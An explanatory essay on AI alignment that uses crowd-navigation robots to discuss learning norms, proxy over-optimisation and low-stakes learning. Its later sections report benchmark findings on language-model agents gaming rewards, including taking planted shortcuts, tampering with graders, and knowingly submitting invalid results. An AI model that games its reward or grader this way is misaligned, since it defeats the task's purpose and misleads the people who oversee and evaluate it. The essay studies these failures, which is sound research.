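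Local variation is inconvenient for crowd robots, but the basic method still works. If people in Tokyo keep left, a robot can count again there and learn to do the same. An international airport is harder because the robot has to decide whose convention applies. Even there, Morton and Hendy's simulation suggests that attentive people may soon settle on a side by themselves, and the robot can then join them.

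### Disagreements that counting can't settle

Matching the majority doesn't benefit everyone when people have firm and opposite views. Suppose that 60% of the people who rate an AI system's answers about assisted dying prefer answer A, and 40% prefer answer B. The usual way of training on preferences gives A a slightly higher reward, so a system that maximises this reward will always give answer A. The 40% would gain by going along with the majority in a corridor, but here they never get the answer they prefer.

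The usual method also can't distinguish this divided group from one in which everyone mildly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time. Recording who gave which answer could reveal the difference if each person rated several pairs. Developers would still have to decide whether overruling the minority is acceptable.

With three options, there may not even be a majority view to follow. Imagine three equally large groups with different ideas about how the system should respond:

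| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Answer fully | Answer with warnings | Decline |
| Group 2 | Answer with warnings | Decline | Answer fully |
| Group 3 | Decline | Answer fully | Answer with warnings |

Two thirds of these people prefer a full answer to one with warnings, two thirds prefer an answer with warnings to a refusal, and two thirds prefer a refusal to a full answer. Whichever response the system gives, a majority would prefer another. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it can't arise in a corridor where the only choice is between left and right.

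*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a problem even before anyone adds up votes. It rejects the common assumption that a person's values amount to a set of preferences, which a machine can represent as a single score and maximize. It argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and across contexts.

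They also argue that some values may have no common scale. A pedestrian can easily weigh half a metre of extra walking against an awkward meeting. But someone who can't choose between caring for a sick parent and taking a job abroad will probably still be unable to choose if the employer adds a thousand dollars to the salary. If the two options had been equal, the extra money would have decided the matter. A reward function can't represent this person's preferences, because it gives every option a number and so must treat one option as better or both as equal.

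Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Walking down a corridor seems to be such a task. For broader systems, they propose standards that suit the system's social role and that everyone affected has agreed on through negotiation. A good tutor, for instance, helps students learn even when they would rather have the answers. People who disagree deeply about politics or religion can often agree about what makes a good tutor.

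This narrows the disputes, but some will remain. Passengers and pedestrians might agree that an airport cart should be safe and considerate but still disagree about who goes first at the doorway. Agreement is probably hardest to reach for a general-purpose assistant, because its role covers almost everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they are offering a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

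Other work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to build AI for people who will go on disagreeing, covers institutions as well as AI systems. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for aligning the two together, using models of value that are richer than a list of preferences. Developers can also ask the public what principles a system should follow, as Anthropic did in 2023 for one of its language models. This gives more people a say, but someone still has to choose whom to ask and how to combine the answers.

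Some researchers aim for appropriate behaviour instead of searching for shared values. In their view, a norm exists when people in a community regularly encourage some behaviour or discourage its opposite, whatever their private reasons. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute calls the skill a machine would need "normative competence". The machine has to notice signs of social approval and disapproval, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust what it does.

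A cart with this skill could learn from scowls as well as from who steps aside, which would be better than relying on people's positions alone. But people who fear a machine or depend on it may hide their disapproval. The machine would then learn mostly from those who can safely complain.

### Learning only what not to do

Perhaps an AI system doesn't need to settle these disputes. One proposal in alignment research divides value learning into learning what to do and learning what not to do. Ordinary AI research already makes systems better at doing what people want. Catastrophes happen when a powerful system doesn't know what it must not do. If a system could infer human norms and reliably follow them, it might avoid catastrophe without knowing everything that people value. People would use such systems as tools, stay in control of the future, and take their time working out what they ultimately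 want.

Norms should be easier to learn than values, according to this argument, because children learn them and most adults follow them fairly well. Researchers can also test norm-following today, using norms that everybody knows. And many norms are compromises that people with different values have worked out, so a machine that learns the norm doesn't have to devise the compromise itself.

People rely on unwritten norms whenever they give instructions. Someone who hires a cleaner doesn't tell them not to smash the vases. A machine could learn some of these norms from the state of a room. If the room has an intact vase and a clean carpet, the people who live there have probably been taking care not to knock things over or walk around in muddy shoes.

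If this proposal is right, crowd navigation is a much closer analogy for learning to make advanced AI safe. A robot can follow the norm of keeping to the right without learning what pedestrians want from life. Advanced AI would need far more norms, but not ambitious value learning. Norm-following would still differ from most narrow value learning, because a norm belongs to a group instead of a single user and usually rules out some actions without picking a best one.

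Disagreement is also less of a problem for prohibitions. People who can't agree on how to live mostly agree that it is wrong to kill, steal or cheat, though they argue about exceptions such as war and assisted dying. The exceptions can matter a lot. For example, a robot that never enters a home uninvited might leave someone inside during a fire.

Prohibitions are harder to learn by watching, however. A robot could record thousands of people walking down a corridor without setting fire to it or whistling, and the recordings wouldn't show that arson is forbidden and whistling is merely uncommon. Language models have much better evidence, since laws, news reports and novels discuss arson at length. They have less evidence about harms that nobody has yet been able to cause.

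This last difficulty is part of a wider objection that fixed norms lag behind a world that AI is changing. A capable system might search for gaps in the rules, but norms can also fail without such a search, because they developed around human abilities. For example, many communities let people say more or less what they like and encourage them to be interesting. This is harmless among people because there are limits to how interesting they can be. A system that followed the same norm with superhuman skill might produce talk so interesting that people can't stop listening.

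Baronchelli (2023), in *Shaping New Norms for AI*, points out that AI develops much faster than societies usually form norms. If the length of the tasks AI can finish keeps growing at its recent pace, it will increase about a thousandfold in three years. A society that takes three years to agree on a norm for one generation of systems will be applying it to very different ones. The walkers in Morton and Hendy's simulation could settle on a side in ten seconds because they could all see what the others were doing and respond immediately.

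Hadfield (2025), in the talk *Alignment is social*, argues that fixed documents such as constitutions are not enough, and that AI systems should adapt as human norms change. This would deal with outdated norms, but it helps less with a new ability for which people have not yet formed norms. A system that learns from disapproval would have no reason to hold back, because nobody has had a chance to disapprove. Developers could tell it to wait or ask whenever the norms are unclear. A robot that meets an unfamiliar crowd may need to wait only a few seconds to see which way people go, but an AI system with a new ability might have to wait for years while competitors' systems carry on.

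## What happens when a learned goal is pursued hard

A machine that pursues a norm hard enough can do harm even if it has learned the norm almost perfectly. Johnson and Kuipers's wheelchair, Vulcan, pursued its norm of keeping right only gently, since other factors could outweigh it. Even so, it ended up further to the right than the pedestrians it had learned from, a small, harmless case of overdoing it.

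The learned cost was a proxy, a measurable or learned score that stands in for what people want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the proxy but fails at what the proxy was meant to measure. How likely this is depends on what kind of errors the proxy has and how many options the system searches.

### Ten routes or ten thousand

Suppose a delivery robot chooses routes by a learned score. Nearly all routes are worth between 0 and 100 points, spread evenly, and the score matches their true worth exactly. But one route in 1,000 runs into a glass wall that the robot's sensors mistake for open floor. Such a route scores 200 because it looks unusually empty, but its true worth is −100. The robot takes the highest-scoring route it has looked at.

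| Routes compared | Chance of choosing a glass wall | Average score of the chosen route | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 92 | 89 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 109 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 163 | −26 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 200 | −100 |

Comparing ten routes is much better than taking the first one, and comparing about 22 is best. Beyond that, more searching turns up routes with glass walls faster than it improves the ordinary routes. The score keeps rising, so an engineer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

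Ordinary testing probably wouldn't give much warning. Across all routes, the correlation between score and true worth is about 0.95, higher than the 0.80 that Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues reached with their learned measure of robot manners. An engineer who checked 100 random routes would have a 90% chance of seeing no glass wall.

Small errors everywhere would do little damage. If the score were wrong about every route, but never by more than 5 points, the robot's choice would always be within 10 points of the best route available, whether it searched 10,000 routes or many more. A proxy with either kind of error could be called "slightly wrong", but rare large errors do little damage only until the search is wide enough to find them.

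The risk depends roughly on the number of options multiplied by the rate of large errors. At a rate of one in 1,000, that product is 0.01 for ten routes and 10 for 10,000 routes. Engineers can reduce the risk by making large errors rarer or by searching less hard. A robot that picked at random from the top-scoring tenth of the 10,000 routes would average about 93 points, better than any row of the table, because only about one in a hundred of those routes has a glass wall. Alignment researchers call this approach quantilisation.

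Vulcan was protected in both respects, because it had few really different ways down a corridor and an error in its counts could at worst send it to the wrong side.

### Things left out of the score

The glass wall example involved a mistake about something the score was supposed to cover. Engineers also leave things out of the score entirely, because those things are hard to measure or because nobody thought of them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when such omissions necessarily lead to bad outcomes.

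The model describes the world by L attributes that people care about, and people are better off when any of them increases. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the system can't raise them all without end. The system is given a proxy goal that includes only some of the attributes and gives a higher score when any of those increases. It pursues this goal until its score is as close as possible to the highest attainable.

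The first result is that if the system reaches a stable state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could give up a little of it and spend the freed resources on raising its score.

Their example is a system that ranks posts for users of a website. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and quality in the proxy. Here is how it goes from a made-up starting point:

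| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy makes people better off at first. The website had neglected revenue and quality, so moving resources towards them helps. Optimising it further leaves people slightly worse off than they were at the start.

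The loss is modest here because nothing falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem describes a much worse outcome, in which true utility eventually drops below any given level. It requires two further assumptions. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Second, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or bad, which is typical when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the last or takes more resources to produce. If the second assumption fails, some incomplete proxies are safe to pursue indefinitely.

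The model also assumes that every omitted attribute uses resources that could otherwise go toward the proxy. This is often true. For example, giving people in a crowd more room usually takes a robot longer. But some things people care about are by-products of what the engineers did measure, and pursuing a fixed proxy wouldn't necessarily destroy those.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the system to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in a suitably built proxy is a true gain. They admit this is hard to arrange, since nobody listed the omitted attributes. The second is for people to keep changing the proxy. In the table, people would stop the system or switch the proxy at the second row, where all four attributes matter equally at the margin.

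Changing the proxy works only under certain conditions. If the system might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain in score, people can't guarantee a better outcome than switching it off at once and gaining nothing. If it never wastes resources, they can secure real improvement by keeping the proxy set to the attributes they currently care about most. They must update the proxy before the system has changed the world too much, so the system must not change things faster than they can react or interfere with the updates. Some harm may also be irreversible by the time anyone notices it.

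### Larger networks and slower commutes

The classic experiments on pursuing a proxy harder are in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately wrote nine flawed proxies across four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. To vary how hard the agents could search, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by factors of between a hundred and ten thousand.

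In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there.

Suppose ten cars on a motorway travel at 20 metres per second if no car joins them and at 18 if one does. If an eleventh car merges, all eleven travel at 18. If it stops on the slip road for good, the average speed is (10 × 20 + 0) / 11, or about 18.2. Stopping therefore improves the proxy, average speed, even though the passengers in the stopped car never get home.

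The true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly. The agents behaved acceptably until the networks passed a certain size, then did something quite different. Pan and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions and point out that extending the trend from smaller networks could not have predicted them. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, as with the glass walls.

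Other ways of strengthening the agents had similar effects:

| What increased | Where | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | *Riverraid* | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of the agent's actions | Traffic | About the same | Fell |
| Share of people tested for infection | COVID | About the same | Fell slightly |

The second row applies directly to robots in crowds. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) gave their robot a choice of 80 actions, combining five speeds with 16 directions. Such a short list makes people's choices easier to interpret, and it also leaves out some precise manoeuvres that a flawed reward might favour.

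Pan and colleagues deliberately chose flawed proxies, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often engineers choose flawed ones. Some readers will also think the larger network had the better policy in the COVID case. It imposed restrictions early, while hospitals were still quiet, and so kept both illness and later restrictions low. It lost true reward because the researchers counted the political harm of acting before people could see the danger.

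Greater ability sometimes helped. In one version of *Riverraid*, the proxy rewarded an aeroplane for staying in the air and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the aeroplane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

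### Robots that leave the crowd, and robots that don't give way

Crowd robots find gaps in their rules too. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, the robot earns 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.25 for a collision, and loses up to 0.1 for coming within 20 centimetres of someone. The reward does not cover where the robot may drive or who gives way to whom.

Li and Garcke (2026), in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, noticed the first omission years later in a widely used descendant of this simulator, with 20 simulated people in a square 12 metres across. Robots could leave the square, drive round the crowd and re-enter at the goal. An established learned policy, CrowdNav++, did this in 16.1% of its successful runs, and Li and Garcke's own policy did it in 19.8%. They put walls around the square and counted touching them as a collision.

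The highest figure, 31.8%, is for ORCA, an older planner that follows hand-written geometric rules and has no reward to maximise, so strong optimisation can't be the whole explanation. Any program that steers away from people may drift out of a crowd if nothing keeps it in. These numbers are good evidence that a popular benchmark had a gap in its rules for years, but they do little to show that harder training makes robots more likely to use such gaps. The gap was also easy to fix, since anyone who plots the robot's path can see it leave the square.

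The second omission may matter more. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, trained one set of policies among simulated people who step aside for the robot and another among people who ignore it. They then tested both sets with both kinds of people, running each policy 1,250 times in each setting. These are the success rates:

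| | Tested with people who step aside | Tested with people who ignore the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with people who step aside | 99.07% | 50.48% |
| Trained with people who ignore the robot | 99.92% | 96.93% |

Every failure in the top right corner was a collision, so a policy that looked almost perfect in its training environment hit somebody about half the time in that setting. Yao and colleagues call this a failure to generalise and recommend training with people who don't react. Real pedestrians mostly adapt to a robot, but someone looking at a phone may not.

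The first set of policies seem to have learned to rely on people to get out of the way. Their reward counted arrivals, collisions and progress towards the goal, and a separate limit applied to how far the robot intruded on the space around people and their predicted paths. Neither depended on who moved aside, so a robot could easily score well by driving at people if they always made way.

That reading is an inference, and success rates can't confirm it. The policies may never have needed to learn what people do when they don't react. A measure of who gave way, like Wenzel and Probst's, could distinguish these explanations. If the robot was leaving the avoiding to people, they would have done most of it even in the successful runs. ORCA also gives some reason for caution. It was not trained to exploit anyone, but it assumes that each party will do its share of the avoiding, and it failed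 badly in Chen and colleagues' tests when the simulated people couldn't see the robot.

Other designers evidently take the danger seriously. *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs* (2024) hides the robot from the simulated people so that the robot won't learn to head straight for its goal and get too close to them. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) does the same to stop the robot from learning to force people to yield, and Li and Garcke give much the same reason. These are reasons for a design choice, not measurements of the danger.

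Yao and colleagues also varied how strictly they limited the robot's intrusions into people's space. When they tripled the allowance, the average successful trip shortened from 18.5 seconds to 13.0, and the collision rate rose from 2.8% to 6.2%. This is the competition for resources that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume, since the robot gains speed by taking space from people. An engineer can tighten this limit again because it is written into the training, but there is no such setting for forms of consideration that nobody has written down.

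### Reward hacking in 2026

Language models have a far larger space to search than a robot with 80 actions, and their training rewards are also proxies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual course of training. Answers with higher scores really are better at first, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual answers. Developers built the scoring system with few examples of such answers, so its scores no longer track quality there. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

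Developers know about this and commonly hold the search back. A standard method trains the model to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the original model),

where the distance compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers. A large β keeps the model close to its old habits, and a small one lets it go further in pursuit of reward. The penalty makes strange answers less likely, but it can't tell a strange bad answer from a strange good one.

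Two recent tests tried to measure how often AI agents cheat, and their results look irreconcilable. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 20.8% to 76.1%, depending on the model, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports rates from 0% to 13.9%.

No model took both tests, but two were close relatives. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Thaman's test and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 76.1% on BaitBench. It is hard to believe that one update made so much difference. The tests themselves differ in almost everything that matters:

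| | BaitBench | Reward Hacking Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has to do | Get the best score it can, and keep trying until time runs out | Complete a task described in a file |
| Where the shortcut comes from | The researchers planted it in the data | Ordinary testing practice, such as leaving the grader's files within reach |
| What honest work achieves | A clearly worse score than the shortcut | A correct result |
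| What counts as cheating | A final solution that uses the shortcut, or whose score collapses on hidden data | A logged action of one of six kinds, such as tampering with the grader |
| Models | Seven, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Thirteen, mostly older |

In one BaitBench task, the agent has to predict a number for each row of a table. Many rows come from the same source, such as one user or one device, and each source has its own hidden offset. The agent can look up a source's offset in the training data, which gives an excellent score on the public test. The hidden test has new sources, so the lookup is useless there. Agents used it, or something equivalent, in 82.5% of runs.

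It is debatable whether all of this counts as cheating. The basic instructions told agents to get the lowest error and to use the public test's answers only through the scoring program. They left out the real aim, which was to predict for new sources. Many human analysts would use the source label too. Prasad and colleagues' definition deliberately includes ordinary optimisation that ends up serving a bad proxy, so their test is a good measure of over-optimisation but a weaker measure of dishonesty.

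The results in the second condition are harder to excuse, because the instructions warned explicitly against leaked data, duplicates and overlapping sources, yet the average rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 improved a lot, from 62.2% to 37.8%, but most of the others barely changed. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall rate, 20.8%, but that figure is misleadingly low because the model logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

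Thaman's agents usually had less to gain from shortcuts, since they could finish the job honestly. When he made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts as they were, every model took them more often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.2%, and the rate for the worst model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. When he made the shortcuts harder to take, by protecting the grader's files and checking each step, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

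One of Thaman's comparisons bears on how hard a system pursues its reward. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were built from the same base model. Developers finished V3 mainly by having it imitate good examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so this is strong evidence that reinforcement learning is linked to the higher rate, but weaker evidence that it is the cause.

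None of these percentages measures how often an agent cheats in ordinary use. That rate depends on how tempting the shortcuts are, how hard the honest work is, and whether anyone has blocked access to the answers.

### Do better models know better?

The danger may shrink as models improve, however, because more capable models understand intentions better. Unlike the agent on the slip road, a modern language model knows what a commute is for. If someone asked it for faster commutes, it would understand that they didn't mean for it to strand a car.

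Some evidence supports this. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had language models play simple grid games designed to test safety, without telling them the aim. In one game, a boat is meant to complete laps of a track but is rewarded for arrow tiles along the way. A reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, worked out that it should go round the track and scored 48.4 on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. A related model without the same reasoning training scored −9.1, and only 22.0 even after the researchers told it to complete laps.

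A third model, GPT-5-mini, got stuck stepping on and off one arrow tile. It collected 9.4 points of visible reward, while the model that did laps as intended collected 24.1, so this was a poor way to get reward even though it looks like a textbook case of reward hacking. Here the more capable system both scored higher and served the designers better, because for a model that could plan far enough ahead, pursuing the visible reward also meant doing what the designers wanted.

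In another game, every model took a forbidden shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. Nobody had told the models it was forbidden, so the result shows at most that they failed to infer the rule. Good results can also be misleading. The reasoning model did very well in a game about accepting interruption, but only because it misidentified the "I" tile, which can shut it down, as an item to collect and walked into it.

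Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the visible reward. The gap between visible and hidden reward widened, and it didn't close when they used larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, or prompted the models to explore. Çağatan and Zhao think the models were capable enough at the start to find a rewarding behavior quickly, and settled on it before trying anything safer.

BaitBench is the more serious problem for the reply. A further AI judge checked the runs that both of its judges had marked as cheating. For six of the seven models, it found signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut in at least 88% of those runs. In about a third of its cheating runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether the method was valid and submitted the result anyway. Those failures had little to do with missing knowledge. The agents had been told to improve a score, and that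 instruction apparently influenced them more than what they had noticed about the shortcut.

A model can understand what people want without being trained to pursue it, and reward training on a proxy pushes it only towards the proxy. A model that understands the purpose of a test is also better able to see how to pass the test without serving that purpose. Good understanding does make it possible to fix the problem with words. The warning fixed it for GPT-5.4, but didn't do so reliably for the other models.

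If developers could make a system pursue its own best understanding of what people mean, that understanding would still be a proxy, but a much better one. If glass walls fooled the delivery robot on only one route in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, its choice from 10,000 routes would have an average true worth of about 81 instead of −100. But if the robot compared a million routes, it would almost certainly choose a glass wall again.

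The reply therefore works if understanding improves faster than search grows, and if training makes systems act on what they understand. The newest models Thaman tested rarely or never cheated on ordinary tasks, which is some reason for optimism about the second condition. They cheated slightly more on harder tasks, which is a reason to test that condition again whenever doing a task honestly takes more steps.

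## Mistakes that can be corrected and mistakes that cannot

A failure can leave engineers unable to test a system again. This rarely happens with a robot that moves among pedestrians. If it bumps into someone, engineers can take it back to the workshop, change its software and send it out again the next morning. They can do this because its designers have deliberately kept its mistakes small, which has little to do with how well the robot learns.

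### Slow wheels, a human on call and an emergency stop

Low speed is probably the most important protection. The food delivery companies Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics say their robots have a top speed of 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians (CBS News, *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*). UnHerd (2026) describes larger robots that weigh over 50 kilograms when loaded and can reach 10 miles per hour. At 5 miles per hour, a 50-kilogram robot has about 125 joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as a 13-kilogram suitcase that has fallen one metre. At 10 miles per hour, it has four times as much energy and, with moderate braking, needs about 5 metres to stop instead of 1.25.

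A human can also take over. One of the designers of the wheelchair Vulcan was ready to do so, and delivery companies use remote operators who monitor the robots and can help steer them.

Designers can also keep collision avoidance separate from what the robot learns, as Vulcan's designers did. Serve's robots make an emergency stop when they sense a pedestrian very close by. With this kind of protection, a robot can learn manners on the job, because anything it learns wrong is likely to make it rude at worst.

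### Protections that fail together

On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in Chicago. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, compares its protections to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice usually covers the holes in another. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that in this crash all three sensors failed at once.

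Three sensors are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 100. If the misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if one obstacle in 1,000 is a sheet of clean glass that none of them can detect, all three will miss the same obstacle at least once in 1,000, a thousand times as often.

Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspects that the change of season played a part, because dirt and snow make glass easier to detect in winter and rain then washes it clean. If he is right, this was distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters.

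Two days later, a Coco robot hit another shelter. The dull light made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator had mistakenly decided to drive through the shelter to get around a post.

Neither crash injured anyone. Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive through one. This is how learning from mistakes that do little harm should work, although here people did most of the learning, by identifying a cause and writing a new rule.

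### When stopping is the danger

Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025 when a Serve delivery robot kept moving into his path. He accelerated to get round it, the robot stopped, and he ran into it. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Serve found that software meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them had instead put the robot in his way. When the robot sensed a person close by, it came to a full stop, which Serve calls its fail-safe state. Chaney said his scooter had malfunctioned since the collision, and Serve promised improvements.

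Two safety features therefore contributed to the collision. Stopping is safe around someone who can stop or sidestep within a stride, but a scooter needs more room to stop or swerve.

A robot can also cause trouble while working as intended. *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements*, published by the walking charity Living Streets, points out that these robots stay on the pavement, so other people have to leave it when there is no room to pass. A wheelchair user may have no dropped kerb nearby, and a guide dog's training may stop it from leading its owner into the road. This campaign letter describes no dated incident, but the problem is plausible. In a report carried by MyJoyOnline, a councillor in Glendale, California, recalls seeing a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person.

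Delivery robot companies consult disabled people. Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) describes contacting disability organisations as one of the first things the company does in a new place. Ordinary performance figures could still hide a robot's failures with disabled people. Suppose one encounter in 200 is with someone who uses a mobility aid. A robot that blocks all of these people and is perfect with everyone else succeeds in 99.5% of its encounters. An engineer who watches the average will think the robot is excellent, even though it may block the same people every day. The robot also gets only one example of the difficult case for every 199 easy ones.

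### A slow robot in front of a bus

The most harmful incident of 2026 in these reports occurred on 26 October, when a small Starship delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, causing standing passengers to fall and injuring up to nine, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The bus also struck the robot, which then drove off.

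The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, reports that Starship blamed the misread light on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the traffic signals. The company diverted its robots from the junction while it investigated. It also disputed the transport company's claim that the robot had left the scene, citing data that showed the robot waiting beside the road for several minutes.

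The robot's low speed did not protect those passengers, because the energy that hurt them came from the bus. The harm a machine can do depends partly on what it can set in motion. An AI agent may send only a few lines of text, but if they are instructions to a bank or a power station, the size of the message does not limit the damage.

Nobody knows how often pavement robots hurt people. UnHerd reports that there is no central tally, and mentions a cyclist in New Jersey who broke his collarbone after an encounter with a robot. Chicago requires companies to report injuries, and two city offices review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, according to the radio station WBEZ. Residents are petitioning the city to publish its safety findings. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) notes that the petition's website had collected more than 350 incident reports by 8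 December 2025. People with complaints are the most likely to visit such a website, and others may not know it exists. The reports also can't be turned into a rate without the number of encounters.

The reports support the weaker claim that most mistakes by pavement robots are minor, a few are serious, and none has prevented people from correcting the next robot.

### The low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano defines a low-stakes setting as one where a small number of decisions cannot do much harm before engineers retrain the system, so only its average behaviour over a long time matters. For AI in general to be low-stakes, all the world's AI systems together must be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize control of resources from people.

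The definition uses three quantities:

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost. It is the gap in expected value between the best and worst choice, assuming that the system behaves well ever afterwards. Lasting damage therefore counts in full.
- k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can use what it has learned from a decision.
- T is the total number of decisions.

Christiano wants the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that has the right goals, to be of order ρk√T. This formula leaves out a constant factor, which the examples below take to be 1.

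The square root comes from the theory of online learning, where a system adjusts its settings after every decision. Large adjustments make it overreact to the latest example, while small ones make it slow to correct old errors. Let η be the size of the adjustments, D the distance between the initial settings and the best ones, and G the fastest rate at which a decision's cost can change with the settings. If the costs are convex, meaning bowl-shaped, the shortfall is at most

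D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

where D²/(2η) is the price of slowness and ηG²T/2 is the price of overreacting. The best compromise is η = D/(G√T), which makes the total DG√T. With four times as many decisions, the possible shortfall only doubles, so the average per decision halves.

In a fleet of 100 robots, about as many as Chicago has, all the robots run the same software, so an error can affect many of them at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports a harmless example in Chicago on 31 August 2026, when an error made several Coco robots change route at the same time and block a pavement. It therefore makes sense to count a whole day of the fleet's work as one decision.

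Suppose 100 robots make deliveries worth $20,000 a day. Each robot has 100 encounters with pedestrians a day, and a badly handled encounter costs $1 in annoyance, so the worst possible day costs $10,000. If the software could also send robots across roads on a red light, the worst day might cost $500,000.

| | After 100 days | After 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the deliveries | $2 million | $50 million |
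| Largest shortfall, worst day $10,000, nightly retraining | $100,000 (5%) | $500,000 (1%) |
| Largest shortfall, worst day $10,000, weekly retraining | $700,000 (35%) | $3.5 million (7%) |
| Largest shortfall, worst day $500,000, nightly retraining | $5 million (250%) | $25 million (50%) |

These are upper limits, so a real fleet could do far better. When the worst outcome is annoyance, the limit soon becomes small compared with the value of the deliveries. With red lights, the limit exceeds that value for the first 625 days, so the service would run for a long time without a useful guarantee.

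Then suppose that one bad day could end the service for good. Over 2,500 days, ρ is now the value of all the deliveries, $50 million, and the limit on the shortfall is $2.5 billion. That guarantee is worthless, because only $50 million is at stake. In general, if V is everything at stake and one decision can destroy it, the limit is Vk√T, which is never less than V and grows with every decision. More data can't fix this, because a system can learn from a mistake only if it has later decisions to improve.

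### Small errors that never go away

Even when ρ is small, the result depends on strong assumptions. Christiano's argument starts from a perfect objective, which gives the exact value of every option. He acknowledges that nobody can compute this, partly because it may take years to learn whether a decision was right. Retraining also needs a signal that reveals the error, so an installation log that omits failures would not help.

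Convexity is also doubtful, because a neural network's training loss isn't shaped like a single bowl, and training can settle on a poor solution. Christiano still expects roughly the same result, because the difficulty of training should hold back the well-behaved system used for comparison as much as the actual one. His argument is informal, and he says he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

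A flaw in the objective is more worrying, since retraining doesn't remove it. If the fleet's score leaves out 10 cents' worth of inconvenience in every encounter, for instance because people have to step aside, the omission adds up to $1,000 a day. After 100 days it has cost $100,000, as much as the largest shortfall from learning with nightly updates over the same period. After 2,500 days the robots may be nearly perfect according to their score, but the omission has cost $2.5 million, five times the largest learning shortfall over that period.

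Christiano warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. No AI system could suddenly seize power, but if people couldn't understand what the systems were doing, things could still get steadily worse without any single step looking alarming enough to stop.

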